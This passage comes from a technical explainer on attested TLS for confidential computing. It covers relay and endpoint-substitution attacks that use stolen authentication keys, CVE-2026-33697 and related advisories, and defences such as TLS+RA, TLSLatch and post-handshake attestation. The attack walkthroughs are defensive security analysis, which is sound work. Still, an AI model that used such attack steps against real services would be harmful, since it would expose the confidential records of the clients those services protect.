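How long a stolen key remains useful depends on the design. In the proxy that Kolga and Albers describe, client and server reuse the same evidence for a long time, so the thief can keep using the key until the client considers that evidence too old. If a product adds a nonce but keeps the same key, the thief needs the real server to produce new evidence for each victim, and the attack works until Halden replaces the key.

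Cocos AI generates a new key pair and new evidence for every connection, which makes the reply much weaker in its case. A key from yesterday's connection is useless today, because the client expects evidence containing both today's nonce and the key in the certificate, and Halden's server would never produce evidence that combines today's nonce with yesterday's key. The attacker has to extract the key while the client is waiting for the handshake to finish. A lasting bug in the server or a predictable key generator might make that possible, but a single past leak is not enough.

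So whether the objection succeeds depends on what the attacker has:

| What the attacker has | Can they already read the records in Halden's TEE? | What the relay or diversion adds |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the TLS key from a broker, backup or load balancer | Not necessarily | Access to the records of every client they can intercept |
| A short leak of the server's memory | Only what was there at the time | Later sessions, if the key is still in use |
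| A slow side channel | Perhaps only a little | Full-speed access to intercepted sessions |
| Lasting control of the server's software | Yes | Very little |
| The attestation key of an unrelated machine | No | Access to the records of clients that accept that machine |

The objection holds for the fourth row, where a better protocol helps least. It does not apply to the first and last rows, because neither attacker has touched the TEE that runs Halden's service.

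### Keeping the key in a more privileged layer

If the danger is a bug in the guest, Halden can keep the key where the guest can't read it. SEV-SNP divides a confidential virtual machine into privilege levels, of which VMPL0 is the most powerful. Kolga and Albers recommend running the operating system and the proxy at VMPL2, and a small program called a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) at VMPL0. The processor stops anything at VMPL2 from reading the SVSM's memory, so an attacker who has taken over the operating system still can't read a key stored there.

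The open-source Coconut-SVSM emulates a TPM at that level. The proxy requests a TLS key pair from it and receives only a handle, a number that refers to the private key. For each handshake, the proxy sends the handle and the data to sign, and the SVSM returns the signature. A thief who copies all of the guest's memory gets the handle, which is useless on another machine. If the SVSM fails to start, the proxy shuts down, because silently falling back to ordinary memory would restore the weakness without Halden knowing. Google Cloud, where Kolga works, offered this as a preview in June 2026.

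Kolga and Albers acknowledge that keeping the key in the SVSM prevents its theft but not its misuse. An attacker who controls the proxy can have the SVSM sign data for as long as that control lasts, possibly including the transcript of a session that ends on the attacker's own computer. Kolga and Albers propose continuously monitoring the proxy and withdrawing its access to the key when it behaves oddly, but this helps only if the monitor detects the misuse.

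Keeping the authentication key in the SVSM does not protect the Diffie-Hellman secrets, the traffic keys or the records, which still pass through the proxy's memory. It therefore protects clients who connect after the break-in better than those who are connected during it. It also helps little if Halden imports a key that also exists on a backup server. The processor enforces the boundary between privilege levels by checking memory accesses, but an interposer reads memory from outside the processor, so there is no obvious reason why the boundary would stop an attack like TEE.fail. The guest can also request evidence itself, with the hash of any key in it. A client that wants the SVSM's protection must therefore check the privilege level in the signed report, as well as whether the report comes from the right machine.

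### CVE-2026-33697

The best-known advisory, MITRE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 through 0.8.2 on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. GitHub published it on 26 March 2026. It describes the relay attack that uses a copied TLS authentication key. According to the entry, the attacker must first extract that key through physical access to the server, a side channel, or a transient execution attack, which exploits traces left by instructions that a processor runs ahead of time and then discards.

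Cocos AI's redesign of its attested TLS in version 0.7.0 did not remove the weakness, and no patch existed when the entry appeared. The entry's recommendations are up-to-date firmware, strict attestation policies and, where possible, certificates from a certification authority on both sides. Up-to-date firmware makes the key harder to steal, but none of these measures binds the evidence to the session.

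The entry is inconsistent about whether version 0.8.2 is affected. Its description includes that version, but its structured list stops just below it. CVEfeed's change history for the entry, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), shows an analysis added on 10 April that includes everything below 0.9.0. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* also presents 0.9.0 as the version that mitigates the flaw, so a user of 0.8.2 should assume it is affected.

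The score also has two versions. GitHub gave the flaw 7.5 out of 10, "high", under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The inputs describe an attacker with local access and low privileges, an attack that is hard to carry out, and severe damage to confidentiality and integrity. The April analysis, evidently from the US standards institute NIST, rates the flaw "medium". It has the same inputs except for scope, which records whether the damage reaches beyond the component that contains the flaw. GitHub thought that it did. Putting both sets of inputs into the published formula gives:

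```
scope changed:     1.08 × (5.76 + 1.15) = 7.46   rounds up to 7.5
scope unchanged:           5.18 + 1.05  = 6.23   rounds up to 6.3
```

In each sum, the first number is the impact and the second is the ease of attack. Both readings are defensible, since the flaw is in Cocos AI's software but its client loses the data. NIST's own page, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, gives no score under the newer CVSS 4.0.

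In its own assessment on 27 March, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, judged that an attacker couldn't automate the attack, and rated the technical impact as total.

### The other advisories

Sardar and colleagues list fourteen published entries against what they call the broader intra-handshake attestation, with scores from 6.3 to somewhere between 9.0 and 10.0. Three of the fourteen are the same Cocos AI flaw: the company's advisory (7.8), the CVE (7.5) and the European Union's copy of it (7.5). The titles of the rest describe several different problems:

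| Problem | Entries | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not bound to the session | Cocos AI's relay flaw, three times | 7.5 to 7.8 |
| | Edgeless Systems, Contrast | 7.4 |
| | Privasys, five entries | 7.4 each |
| | Cocos AI, when checking Intel TDX evidence | 9.1 |
| Client accepts evidence with empty report data | Cocos AI, when checking AMD SEV-SNP evidence | 9.1 |
| Diversion | Privasys | 7.4 |
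| Software changes between the check and its use | Privasys | 6.3 |
| Policies that miss some substituted software images | Edgeless Systems, Contrast | 9.0 to 10.0 |

Ten entries therefore concern session binding, and they describe eight separate advisories. Five of those come from Privasys, a vendor that maintains its own versions of TLS libraries. On 3 September it published all five for the same fault, one each for its modified Rust library, its modified Go library, two server platforms and its client code. A day later it archived the intra-handshake versions of the two libraries and moved to post-handshake attestation.

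Edgeless Systems followed its relay advisory of 29 July with another on 24 August, which has the highest score on the list. Contrast generates policies that specify which software images may run, and those policies failed to detect some substitutions. Markus Rudy found the flaw, and Bu and Sardar found it independently. Even a perfect link between the evidence and the session would not have fixed it, because the client would still have had a secure connection to the wrong software.

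The advisory on empty report data concerns binding more closely, but it reports a programming mistake rather than a design flaw. According to its title, the code could accept evidence in which the report data was nil, empty or missing. If a client skips the comparison with its own hash, an attacker may not need the server's private key, since any acceptable evidence without report data could pass. That would explain why the score is higher than for the relay flaw. A ProVerif model wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the modelled client always makes the comparison. The 9.1 advisory about Intel TDX may report the same kind of mistake, as its title limits the problem to one verification path, whereas the relay flaw affected both platforms.

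A developer can add a missing comparison in a few lines without changing the protocol. The relay flaw remains even in code that follows the protocol correctly, so the developer has to change what goes into the evidence or when the client receives it.

Sardar and colleagues say 26 more entries are under review or disclosure, eight of them confirmed by the developers. The scores for these entries are the researchers' own preliminary estimates.

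### How severe is it?

The researchers regard attested TLS as one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They note that CVE-2026-33697 has a severity score of 7.5, while hardware attacks score from 2.5 to 5.9. They add that Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that exposed the memory of a large share of the web's servers, also scores 7.5.

These comparisons are weak. TEE.fail and WireTap have no scores because they have no CVE, and vendors who exclude physical attacks from their threat models have little reason to request one. More importantly, according to the official entry for Cocos AI, the attacker must steal a key, and hardware attacks are among the ways to do it. A flaw that can only be exploited after a hardware attack isn't more dangerous than that attack just because it has a higher score. Anyone on the internet could exploit Heartbleed without a key. Sardar and colleagues make a stronger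 argument when they write that intra-handshake attestation fails even if the attacker has no physical access, since Halden can lose a key through a bug or a careless backup.

To support its view that the hardware remains sound, Anjuna cites Sardar's own remark that users of confidential computing have to trust the manufacturer anyway. It recommends attesting the machines first, then giving those that pass a shared secret, which they use to set up the connection. It argues that having the secret then proves that a machine passed attestation. This is true only while nobody has copied the secret, so Anjuna's design, at least as Anjuna describes it, depends on the same kind of assumption as the protocols it criticises.

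Some of the wider reporting goes beyond the evidence. SC Magazine UK names Meta's Private Processing and Contrast as affected in the same sentence as the CVE, but the official CVE entry covers only Cocos AI. Sardar and colleagues list Germany's federal information security office among those who have confirmed the problem. The statement they quote fairly warns that confidential computing alone can't meet the requirements for digital sovereignty and leaves dependencies on services such as key management, but it doesn't mention relay attacks.

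Anjuna's questions for buyers include whether a machine that never passed attestation could obtain the key that authenticates the session. This question is more useful to the hospital than any of the scores. If Halden loads that key from outside, or shares it with a load balancer, the answer is probably yes, and the hospital needs a protocol that stays secure even if the key leaks.

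## Binding evidence to the key exchange of the current session

Halden uses the same authentication key in many connections, and a copy of it works as well as the original. The Diffie-Hellman secret g^xy lasts for only one handshake, only the two machines that took part can compute it, and nobody has a reason to keep it on a backup server or a load balancer. If Halden's program puts a value that depends on this secret into the report data, the hospital can check that value against its own copy of the secret. An attacker in the middle shares one secret with the hospital and a different one with Halden's machine, so the value in the report fails the hospital's check.

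In 2006, Stumpf and co-authors designed a protocol that binds evidence to the session's key exchange without using TLS. Weinhold and colleagues built this kind of binding into TLS 1.3 and called the result TLS+RA.

### The linking hash

TLS+RA carries the nonce and the evidence in the same messages as the TLS attestation draft. The difference is in the report data. Once the server has computed the shared secret, it calculates a linking hash and asks the platform to sign it:

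```
linking hash = H( ClientHello || ServerHello || g^xy )
report data  = linking hash
```

The ClientHello contains the nonce, so the evidence is fresh. The client knows all three inputs and can repeat the calculation.

The relay from the earlier example shows the effect. To keep the numbers short, the toy hash here covers only the nonce, the two key shares and the secret, joined in that order:

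| Session | Nonce | Client's share | Server's share | Secret | Linking hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and Halden | 7315 | 11 | 7 | 75 | 2198 |
| Hospital and attacker | 7315 | 28 | 27 | 61 | 7477 |
| Hospital and Halden, undisturbed | 7315 | 28 | 7 | 51 | 9201 |

Halden's machine signs evidence containing 2198. The attacker forwards it, signs the hospital's transcript with the copied authentication key, and passes every check that the earlier designs make. But the hospital has calculated 7477, not 2198, so it aborts before sending any records. The attacker could instead forward both key shares unchanged. The evidence would then contain 9201 and the hospital would accept it, but the attacker doesn't know the secret 51 and can only pass on encrypted data.

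The hash covers the messages as well as the secret to guard against another attack. If an attacker sends a key share of 1 to both sides, both compute the secret 1, whatever x and y they picked, so a hash of the secret alone would be the same in both sessions. The messages still differ, because one session has the shares 28 and 1 and the other has 1 and 7. TLS software is supposed to reject such degenerate shares, so hashing the messages is a second safeguard.

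Weinhold and colleagues say that without the secret, the hash would cover only public information and a relay would be possible. In the example, though, the key shares already differ between the two sessions, so a hash of the messages alone would also expose the attacker. Including the secret helps when the software that requests the evidence can see the handshake but does not run it, since that software could otherwise get evidence for a connection that ends elsewhere. It doesn't help if the TEE signs any report data that a caller supplies, because the attacker, who knows 61, can calculate 7477 and ask the TEE to sign it.

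### Independent deployment and independent failure

Besides stopping relays, one of the aims of Weinhold and colleagues is independent deployment, which means that certificates stay as they are. A certification authority doesn't need to know about TEEs, a hardware maker doesn't need to know about domain names, and Halden can serve one name from machines with different kinds of TEE. Designs that put evidence in the certificate don't allow this, because each certificate then fits only one kind of machine.

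Independent failure means that if one of the two proofs breaks, the other still holds. In TLS+RA, the authentication key signs the transcript and the attestation key signs the linking hash. Each signature covers the same key exchange, and neither depends on the other key:

| What the attacker has stolen | What the hospital can still rely on |
|---|---|
| Halden's TLS authentication key | The session ends in a TEE running approved software |
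| An attestation key | The session ends at a machine that holds the key for halden.example |
| Both | Neither |

In the first row, the attacker can no longer relay. They can still set up a rogue server, but Weinhold and colleagues point out that it must have the hardware and software the client expects. The second row depends on the researchers' stated assumption that stealing an attestation key doesn't also reveal the TLS key inside the TEE. A key broker that checks only the measurement undermines that assumption, because it gives the certified key to anyone who can forge the evidence. One theft then leads to the third row, so Halden's own key management can undo the protocol's separation of the two proofs.

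The TLS attestation draft does not meet this requirement. Weinhold and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the draft, explain that it links evidence to the TLS private key to work with a related standard, so a leak of that key allows a relay attack.

TLS+RA also requires the TLS library, the application and every security-critical component they depend on to run inside the TEE, so that the measurement covers them. Weinhold and colleagues argue for the protocol's security in prose, without a machine-checked model like those used to find flaws in the earlier designs.

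### What TLS+RA costs

The prototype uses OpenSSL's existing callbacks for adding extensions and checking certificates. TLS has a standard way to export secret values to applications, but OpenSSL allows this only after the handshake, which is too late to put anything into the evidence. The prototype therefore adds a function to OpenSSL that calculates the linking hash as soon as the shared secret exists. The format of TLS messages on the network doesn't change, but whoever deploys the protocol has to maintain a modified version of OpenSSL.

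The tests used AMD SEV-SNP on an Amazon virtual machine, a firmware TPM in a desktop computer, and a separate TPM chip attached to a Raspberry Pi. Each latency figure is the mean of 100 handshakes. The protocol also ran on an emulator of Arm's architecture, but the emulator can't give meaningful timings.

SEV-SNP took 6 milliseconds to produce a report. When the researchers simulated a network delay of 80 milliseconds in each direction, roughly that of a connection between continents, TLS+RA made the handshake 5 percent longer. The separate TPM chip took 210 milliseconds, which raised the overhead to 1.3 times the length of the ordinary handshake, about the ratio of 210 milliseconds to the 160-millisecond round trip. The TDX machines that Flashbots measured took about 39 milliseconds per piece of evidence, which would add roughly a quarter of a 160-millisecond round trip.

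TLS+RA adds no round trips. A version built for comparison, which attests after the handshake, more than doubled the handshake time with SEV-SNP at network delays of 10 milliseconds or more. TLS+RA transferred a gibibyte about as fast as ordinary TLS because it uses the same encryption. Sending data through a second encrypted channel inside the first was slower.

### A repair that reaches level 2

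In their paper on the relay attacks, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet also propose a repair that combines a cryptographic binder with a change to the CertificateVerify message. The repair reaches level 2, which requires the client and server to agree on the handshake traffic key. None of the seven values the researchers tested reaches that level.

TLS+RA was not among those seven, but it should also reach level 2, because its handshake traffic key depends on g^xy and the two hello messages, which are also the inputs to the linking hash. If two sessions have the same linking hash, they have the same inputs and therefore the same handshake traffic key.

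TLS+RA needs an additional function in the library but leaves the signature in CertificateVerify as the standard defines it. The other repair changes that message, and therefore TLS itself. The charter of SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport), the Internet Engineering Task Force's working group for attested TLS, doesn't allow changes to TLS. Sardar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the binding mechanisms they study are outside the charter, so a sound repair may have no way to become a standard there.

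### Why level 3 is circular

At level 3, client and server would have to agree on the application traffic key, which encrypts the hospital's records. To reach that level directly, the server would have to put something derived from this key into the report data. The slides by Sardar and colleagues show which part of the transcript each key depends on, and following the dependencies leads back to the start:

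```
evidence                 needs  the report data
report data              needs  the application traffic key
application traffic key  needs  the hash of ClientHello ... server Finished
that hash                needs  the Certificate message
Certificate message      needs  the evidence
```

The server needs the key to produce the evidence, but the key depends on a transcript that includes the evidence. The server could guess the key, produce evidence for the guess and check whether the resulting transcript gives that key, but with a 256-bit key each attempt would succeed with a probability of about 1 in 2^256.

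There are two ways to break this circular dependency, and both change TLS. The server could send the evidence in a new message after its Finished, when the application traffic key already exists. Or the two sides could leave the evidence out of the transcript hash, but then TLS would no longer authenticate one of its own handshake messages. In *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful*, a November version of their working draft, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) rule out the first option because the SEAT charter doesn't allow new handshake messages. They conclude that intra-handshake attestation alone can't achieve level 3, a firmer conclusion than they gave in September.

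The circular dependency is mathematical, but the lack of a later message to carry the evidence is because of a working group rule. A protocol can avoid the problem without changing TLS by sending the evidence after the handshake.

### Does the missing level matter?

Sardar and colleagues consider level 2 insufficient because the records travel under the application traffic key. The records do travel under that key, but this doesn't show that an attacker can read them when level 2 holds.

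Suppose the attacker has Halden's authentication key, and the evidence binds the session at level 2. The hospital and Halden's TEE then share the same g^xy and the same hello messages. To read the records, the attacker needs the application traffic key, which they can't calculate without g^xy. They might try to make the two sides disagree by changing the Certificate message in transit, but that message is encrypted under a key that also comes from g^xy. The key for the server's Finished comes from g^xy too, so when the hospital accepts Finished, only the TEE can have sent it, and it covers the transcript that the hospital has seen. The ordinary TLS handshake therefore ensures that both sides derive the same application traffic key, even though the evidence alone binds the session only at level 2.

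The argument fails if the attacker knows g^xy, for example because the server's random numbers were predictable or the TLS software runs outside the TEE. Level 3 wouldn't help either, because the attacker could still calculate the application traffic key from g^xy and the transcript, even when the evidence is bound to the correct key. If the attacker has stolen the secrets that protect the handshake but doesn't know g^xy, they could make the two sides derive different application traffic keys. They couldn't calculate either key, so the connection would break and nobody would read the records.

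The hospital therefore seems to lose little from the missing level, as long as the measured program runs TLS inside the TEE and chooses its secrets well.

Other objections to evidence inside the handshake apply at every level. Sardar and colleagues note that anyone who opens a connection receives details of the server's hardware and firmware before the server knows who they are. They add that such evidence can typically describe only the machine's state at startup, and that handshakes can time out if the evidence takes too long.

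Most vendors have moved attestation out of the TLS handshake instead of fixing it there. Cocos AI described its new design as level 2 binding that fixes the relay flaw, while Sardar and colleagues record the same release as a move to post-handshake attestation. In their November list, the only implementations still using intra-handshake attestation are Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing.

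### TLSLatch

TLS+RA needs a modified TLS library, which is a problem for a hospital whose software uses the library that came with its operating system. Gu and colleagues avoid this with TLSLatch, which binds evidence to the key exchange from outside the library. TLSLatch consists of an observer in Halden's confidential virtual machine and a gate on the hospital's computer.

1. The hospital's program starts an ordinary TLS connection, and the gate lets the ClientHello through.
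2. Halden's server answers. The observer reads the ServerHello as it leaves the machine and notes the server's key share g^y and the local connection that sent it.
3. The observer hashes a label for the server's role, the name of the Diffie-Hellman group and g^y, and requests evidence with that hash in the report data.
4. The rest of the server's handshake messages reach the hospital, whose TLS library checks the certificate and the signature as usual.
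5. The gate holds back everything the hospital's program now tries to send, including its Finished message and any records.
6. The client side of TLSLatch calculates the hash from the ServerHello that it received and compares it with the evidence. If the evidence passes, the gate releases the waiting data and steps aside for the rest of the connection. Otherwise it drops them.

The server can send its part of the handshake before it hears from the client again, which leaves time to check the evidence while the gate is closed. The application, the TLS library, the certificate and the application protocol do not change, and there is no second layer of encryption. Load balancers can also stay, as long as they forward the encrypted connection without decrypting it.

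In the relay, the evidence from Halden's server covers its share, 7, but the hospital has received 27, so the gate stays closed. The hash leaves out the client's share, but this doesn't help an attacker who sends their own share, 11, to Halden and passes Halden's share and evidence on to the hospital. The evidence would match, but the hospital would calculate the secret 51 from 28 and 7, while the attacker and Halden would have the secret 75. Without knowing 51, the attacker can't produce a valid Finished message, so the hospital's TLS library ends the connection.

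The hash has a weakness in a rarer case because, as Gu and colleagues define it, it contains nothing that the client chose. If someone learns Halden's secret y = 9 from one handshake and keeps the evidence for the share 7, they could later reuse the share and its evidence with another client. That client would calculate the same hash and have no reason to suspect that the share was old. TLS+RA prevents this because its linking hash includes the nonce and the client's share. TLSLatch's mode for connections where both sides produce evidence also prevents it, since the server's evidence then covers the client's share too.

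#### What replaces the secret

Sardar and colleagues argue that evidence must depend on a shared secret. They say the successor to the withdrawn TLS attestation draft is open to relay attacks because its binding value contains no such secret. TLSLatch's binding value doesn't contain one either, since g^y is public. Gu and colleagues nevertheless argue that a stolen authentication key alone doesn't let an attacker substitute another endpoint.

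The argument makes four assumptions. First, nobody can forge evidence or find two inputs with the same hash. Second, the observer endorses only key shares that the protected TLS endpoint generated and uses, and the matching secrets never leave the TEE. Third, the gate releases data only after the evidence check and the ordinary TLS checks have passed. Fourth, TLS 1.3 keeps data confidential as long as its Diffie-Hellman secrets are safe.

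The design depends mostly on the second assumption. A packet leaving a machine doesn't prove that the machine made its contents. Suppose Halden's approved image includes a program that forwards connections to an ordinary server elsewhere. The forwarded ServerHello leaves through a local connection like any other, so the observer could endorse a share whose secret is outside the TEE. Gu and colleagues concede that watching packets doesn't prove that the keys stay inside the TEE. They rely on the approved operating system and TLS library for that, so the hospital has to check that the image contains no such forwarder. The observer reports only on connections it has seen, never on a share supplied by a caller, and it checks that the connection is still active before requesting evidence.

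In TLS+RA, the software that produces the report data must know the secret, so a forwarder couldn't supply the linking hash for a connection that ends elsewhere. TLSLatch replaces that check with an assumption about the image, which lets the TLS library stay unchanged. Neither design has been shown to be safe for early data, which a client sends in the first message of a resumed connection. When a TLSLatch client sends early data, the server has no new key share to attest, so Gu and colleagues disable both early data and the shorter handshake for returning clients.

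#### Timings

The test server ran in a confidential virtual machine on a Hygon processor, using its CSV technology. The Linux client ran in a second confidential virtual machine, and the other clients were a Windows 11 computer and an Apple M4 machine. All the clients were close to the server, with round trips of 0.26 to 1.2 milliseconds.

| | Linux | Windows | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a 1 KB request with TLSLatch | 6.09 ms | 13.04 ms | 10.53 ms |
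| Extra time for a 64 MB transfer, against ordinary TLS | 4.6% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

TLS+RA took 6.10 milliseconds for the small request on Linux, so keeping the library unmodified added almost no delay. TLSLatch's delay is largely fixed per connection, and it stayed between 3.7 and 4.0 milliseconds as the researchers raised the round-trip time from 0.3 to 100 milliseconds. On average, producing the evidence took 3.4 milliseconds of this and checking it took 0.2.

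Each piece of evidence takes a fixed 3.4 milliseconds to produce, so a busy server that produces evidence one piece at a time is limited to just under 300 pieces a second. TLSLatch and TLS+RA both levelled off at between 270 and 290 requests a second when every request opened a new connection. The limit would hardly affect a service whose clients keep connections open.

Gu and colleagues also offer a batch mode that removes the gate. The client and server log each handshake, and every five seconds the server produces one piece of evidence for the whole batch. With 64 concurrent requests, this reached 94 percent of the throughput of ordinary TLS, but the oldest connection in each batch waited more than four seconds on average for confirmation. An attacker who had diverted the hospital's connection would already have the records by then, so batch mode can detect the attack but not prevent it.

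### The resources for endpoint substitution

TLS+RA and TLSLatch stop someone who has only Halden's authentication key. To work out what else an attacker might have, Gu and colleagues describe the attacks by their outcome, which they call an endpoint-substitution relay. In such a relay, the client accepts an endpoint and sends it a secret request, the attacker recovers the request, and the genuine service computes the answer so that nothing looks wrong. The term doesn't cover reading data from a session that the client honestly established with Halden.

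An attacker may draw on three resources:

- **Service identity:** whatever the client requires as proof of the name, such as the private key for halden.example. If the client accepts self-signed certificates, anyone can make this for free.
- **An accepted environment:** a running TEE whose evidence the client's policy accepts.
- **Copied receiving state:** the secret that the evidence endorses and that lets its holder receive data in the TEE's place.

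Two combinations are enough:

```
(1)  service identity + accepted environment
(2)  service identity + copied receiving state + any computer
```

In the relay against designs that report the server's public key, the receiving state is the TLS authentication key. The same key is also the service identity, so a thief who steals it has both resources in combination (2) at once and needs only an ordinary computer. Gu and colleagues sort the existing designs by whether they allow this:

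| Design | Receiving state | Does the service's credential include it? | How long the binding lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS with a certificate from an authority | TLS authentication key | Yes | As long as the key |
| HTTPA, which opens an attested channel inside HTTPS | A key that unwraps session secrets | No | Until the service renews it |
| TLS+RA | The server's current secret y | No | One session |
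| TLSLatch | The server's current secret y | No | One session |

Binding evidence to the key exchange makes combination (2) much harder because the attacker has to copy y out of the TEE during the handshake. In TLS+RA, a stolen y is also useless for the next connection. Gu and colleagues accept lifetimes longer than one session, as long as the service credential is kept separate from the receiving state and the lifetime is limited. A key that Halden renews every few hours can meet both conditions.

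### What session binding cannot stop

Combination (1) doesn't involve any copied state, so it remains open however well a protocol binds the session. Suppose an attacker has copied Halden's certified key from a load balancer and controls a TDX machine that the hospital's policy accepts:

1. The attacker redirects the hospital's connection to this machine, which has the approved measurement and holds the copied key.
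2. The machine picks its own secret y, sends its own key share and signs CertificateVerify with Halden's key.
3. It calculates the linking hash of this session and obtains evidence for it. Every statement in the evidence is true.
4. The hospital calculates the same hash, because it is a party to the same session, and sends the records.
5. The attacker gets the records out of the machine, sends them to Halden over a separate connection and returns the genuine answer.

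A binding check compares the session described in the evidence with the client's own session. Here they are the same session, so the check would pass even with a perfect level 3 binding. Weinhold and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their protocol when they allow for a rogue server with the expected hardware and software.

The fifth step is the difficult one. If the approved program never reveals its data, the attacker owns a machine they can't read, and the attack fails. Gu and colleagues therefore require, for combination (1), that the attacker can recover the request. This can happen in several ways. The program may take the address of its database from a settings file that the measurement doesn't cover. The policy may accept an older version of the program with a known leak. Or the attacker may put an interposer on the memory of a machine in their own building. An attacker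 with a stolen attestation key has an easier task, because they can forge evidence for an ordinary computer. The model excludes this case by assuming that nobody can forge evidence, but session binding doesn't prevent it, because the attacker can put the right linking hash into the forged evidence.

How hard the two resources are to obtain depends on whether Halden publishes its program and which machines the hospital's policy accepts. If the program is public and the policy accepts any genuine TDX machine, anyone can rent an accepted environment by the hour. The main barriers are then the certified key and whatever stops the attacker from reading the machine. A key broker that checks only the measurement removes the certified key barrier.

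Gu and colleagues distinguish environments that only the hardware maker vouches for from those that the service or cloud provider has also authorised. The second kind is harder to rent, and a check on who runs the machine, such as the one *TEE Anchor* proposes, also aims to restrict access to such environments. But they caution that the provider's approval is a separate barrier only if an attacker can't obtain it in the same way as everything else the attack requires. The approval wouldn't stop a cloud operator who holds Halden's key and hosts Halden's machines.

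## Attestation after the handshake

Evidence sent during the handshake can't refer to the application traffic key, because that key depends on the message that carries the evidence. Once the handshake is over, the key exists and the transcript no longer changes. In post-handshake attestation, the hospital's client opens an ordinary TLS connection to halden.example, holds back the hospital's records, and asks for evidence over that connection.

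*Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft (draft-fossati-seat-expat), describes how to perform attestation after the handshake using an existing part of TLS, the exported authenticator. RFC 9261 defined exported authenticators in 2022 to let either end of an open connection prove its identity again. An exported authenticator consists of the same three messages that a server uses to authenticate itself in the handshake: Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished. The TLS library creates and checks these messages, and the application sends them over the connection like any other data.

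### One attestation over an open connection

1. The client and Halden's server complete a full TLS 1.3 handshake. The client checks the certificate for halden.example as usual but sends no records.
2. The client gets a nonce from its verifier and has its TLS library build a request containing it. An empty extension in the request, cmw_attestation, tells the server that the client can handle evidence.
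3. Halden's program in the TEE asks its own TLS library to export a value from the connection's secrets, with the nonce as an input. It hashes this value together with its public key and has the platform sign the result as report data.
4. The library puts the evidence in a Certificate message, signs it with the TLS authentication key and adds Finished. The application sends all three messages.
5. The client's library checks the certificate, the signature and Finished. The client exports the same value from its own end, repeats the hash and compares the result with the report data, or leaves the comparison to the verifier. The verifier appraises the evidence.
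6. If every check passes, the client sends the records.

The server can request evidence from the client in the same way. The binding value takes two lines:

```
exported value = TLS-Exporter("Attestation", nonce, 32)
report data    = H( public key || exported value )
```

The 32 is the length in bytes. The July revision still gives the label inconsistently, as "Attestation" in one section and "Attestation Binding" in another. Two developers who followed different sections would get different values, and every legitimate connection between their programs would fail.

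### Why this reaches the application traffic key

TLS derives the exporter secret alongside the application traffic secrets:

```
client application traffic secret = Derive-Secret(Main Secret, "c ap traffic", ClientHello ... server Finished)
exporter secret                   = Derive-Secret(Main Secret, "exp master",   ClientHello ... server Finished)
```

TLS derives the exporter secret and the application traffic secret from the same Main Secret and messages up to the server's Finished, using different labels. If the client and the TEE export the same value for the same nonce, then by the same reasoning that ordered the three levels, they must have the same exporter secret, Main Secret and messages. They therefore have the same application traffic secret, which is level 3. The evidence doesn't contain the traffic key, and nobody can calculate the key from the exported value.

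The relay attack with the copied authentication key now fails. In the toy example, the linking hashes 2198 and 7477 stand for the exporter secrets of the two sessions, and the hospital's new nonce is 4061. The toy exporter joins a session's secret and the nonce, then takes the remainder after division by 9,973. Halden's public key is still 48206317.

| Session | Exporter secret | Exported value | Report data |
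|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and Halden | 2198 | 3569 | 7871 |
| Hospital and attacker | 7477 | 6480 | 809 |

The attacker forwards the nonce to Halden and receives genuine evidence containing 7871. The hospital expects 809 and closes the connection. As with the linking hash, the protection fails if Halden's TEE signs whatever report data a caller supplies. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues therefore require that only signed code can request evidence, and that the measurement cover the TLS software, including the code that runs after the handshake.

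The binding also depends on evidence generated for this connection. The draft allows the passport model, in which Halden presents a verifier's earlier result. In that case, the draft calls for checking the verifier's signature and the client's policy, but not for comparing anything with the exporter, so the earlier result doesn't tie the machine to the current session.

In an August 2026 version of the working draft against intra-handshake attestation, Sardar and his co-authors wrote only that they "believe" post-handshake attestation alone can achieve level 3. In July, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues described their formal analysis as work in progress. The key derivation makes this belief very plausible, but it covers only the link between the evidence and the keys. A formal model would also have to include what the application does between the end of the handshake and the end of the attestation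 check.

### An extra round trip and a waiting application

With a network delay of 80 milliseconds in each direction, a TLS 1.3 client can normally send its first record 160 milliseconds after its ClientHello. With post-handshake attestation, the client can request evidence alongside its Finished message, and the evidence arrives 320 milliseconds after the ClientHello, plus the time needed to produce it. A program that opens a new connection for every record incurs this delay each time.

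Returning clients can't use TLS's shorter handshake to reduce this work, because Sardar, Fossati and colleagues prohibit it, along with early data. The TLS library can resume a session on its own, with no information about whether the application has checked any evidence, so records might go out on the resumed session before attestation finishes. Every reconnection therefore needs a full handshake and new evidence. If a restart makes 10,000 clients reconnect to one of the TDX hosts that Flashbots measured, which can produce about 25 pieces of evidence a second, the last client waits almost seven minutes.

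Attestation after the handshake also makes the application responsible for checking the evidence before it sends data. When the evidence is part of the handshake, a failed check ends the connection before the application can use it. After an ordinary handshake, the connection works even if no one has asked for evidence. If a programmer forgets the check, or the software opens a second connection in the background without repeating it, the program runs normally and sends records to an unverified machine.

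Someone also has to define how the application carries the messages. *Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation*, a related IETF draft, points out that RFC 9261 doesn't specify how the two sides signal requests, responses and errors. Each application protocol needs its own convention, so a solution for web traffic won't automatically work for a database connection.

Attestation after the handshake fails when a proxy ends the TLS connection. If Halden's load balancer decrypts the traffic, the hospital exports a value from its connection to the load balancer, while the TEE exports one from a separate connection. The values differ, as they do in a relay, and the client refuses to send anything. This is the right result, but it means Halden has to reorganise its network. The same happens if the hospital's own network decrypts outgoing traffic to inspect it. Binding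 evidence to the key exchange during the handshake has the same effect, so proxies are not a reason to prefer either timing.

### Checking a machine again during a long session

Evidence describes a machine as it was when the platform signed the evidence. Suppose the hospital keeps a connection open from Monday to Friday and an intruder replaces part of Halden's software on Tuesday. Monday's evidence is still genuine and the session is still bound to the right machine, but the hospital is now using a machine that has changed since it was checked.

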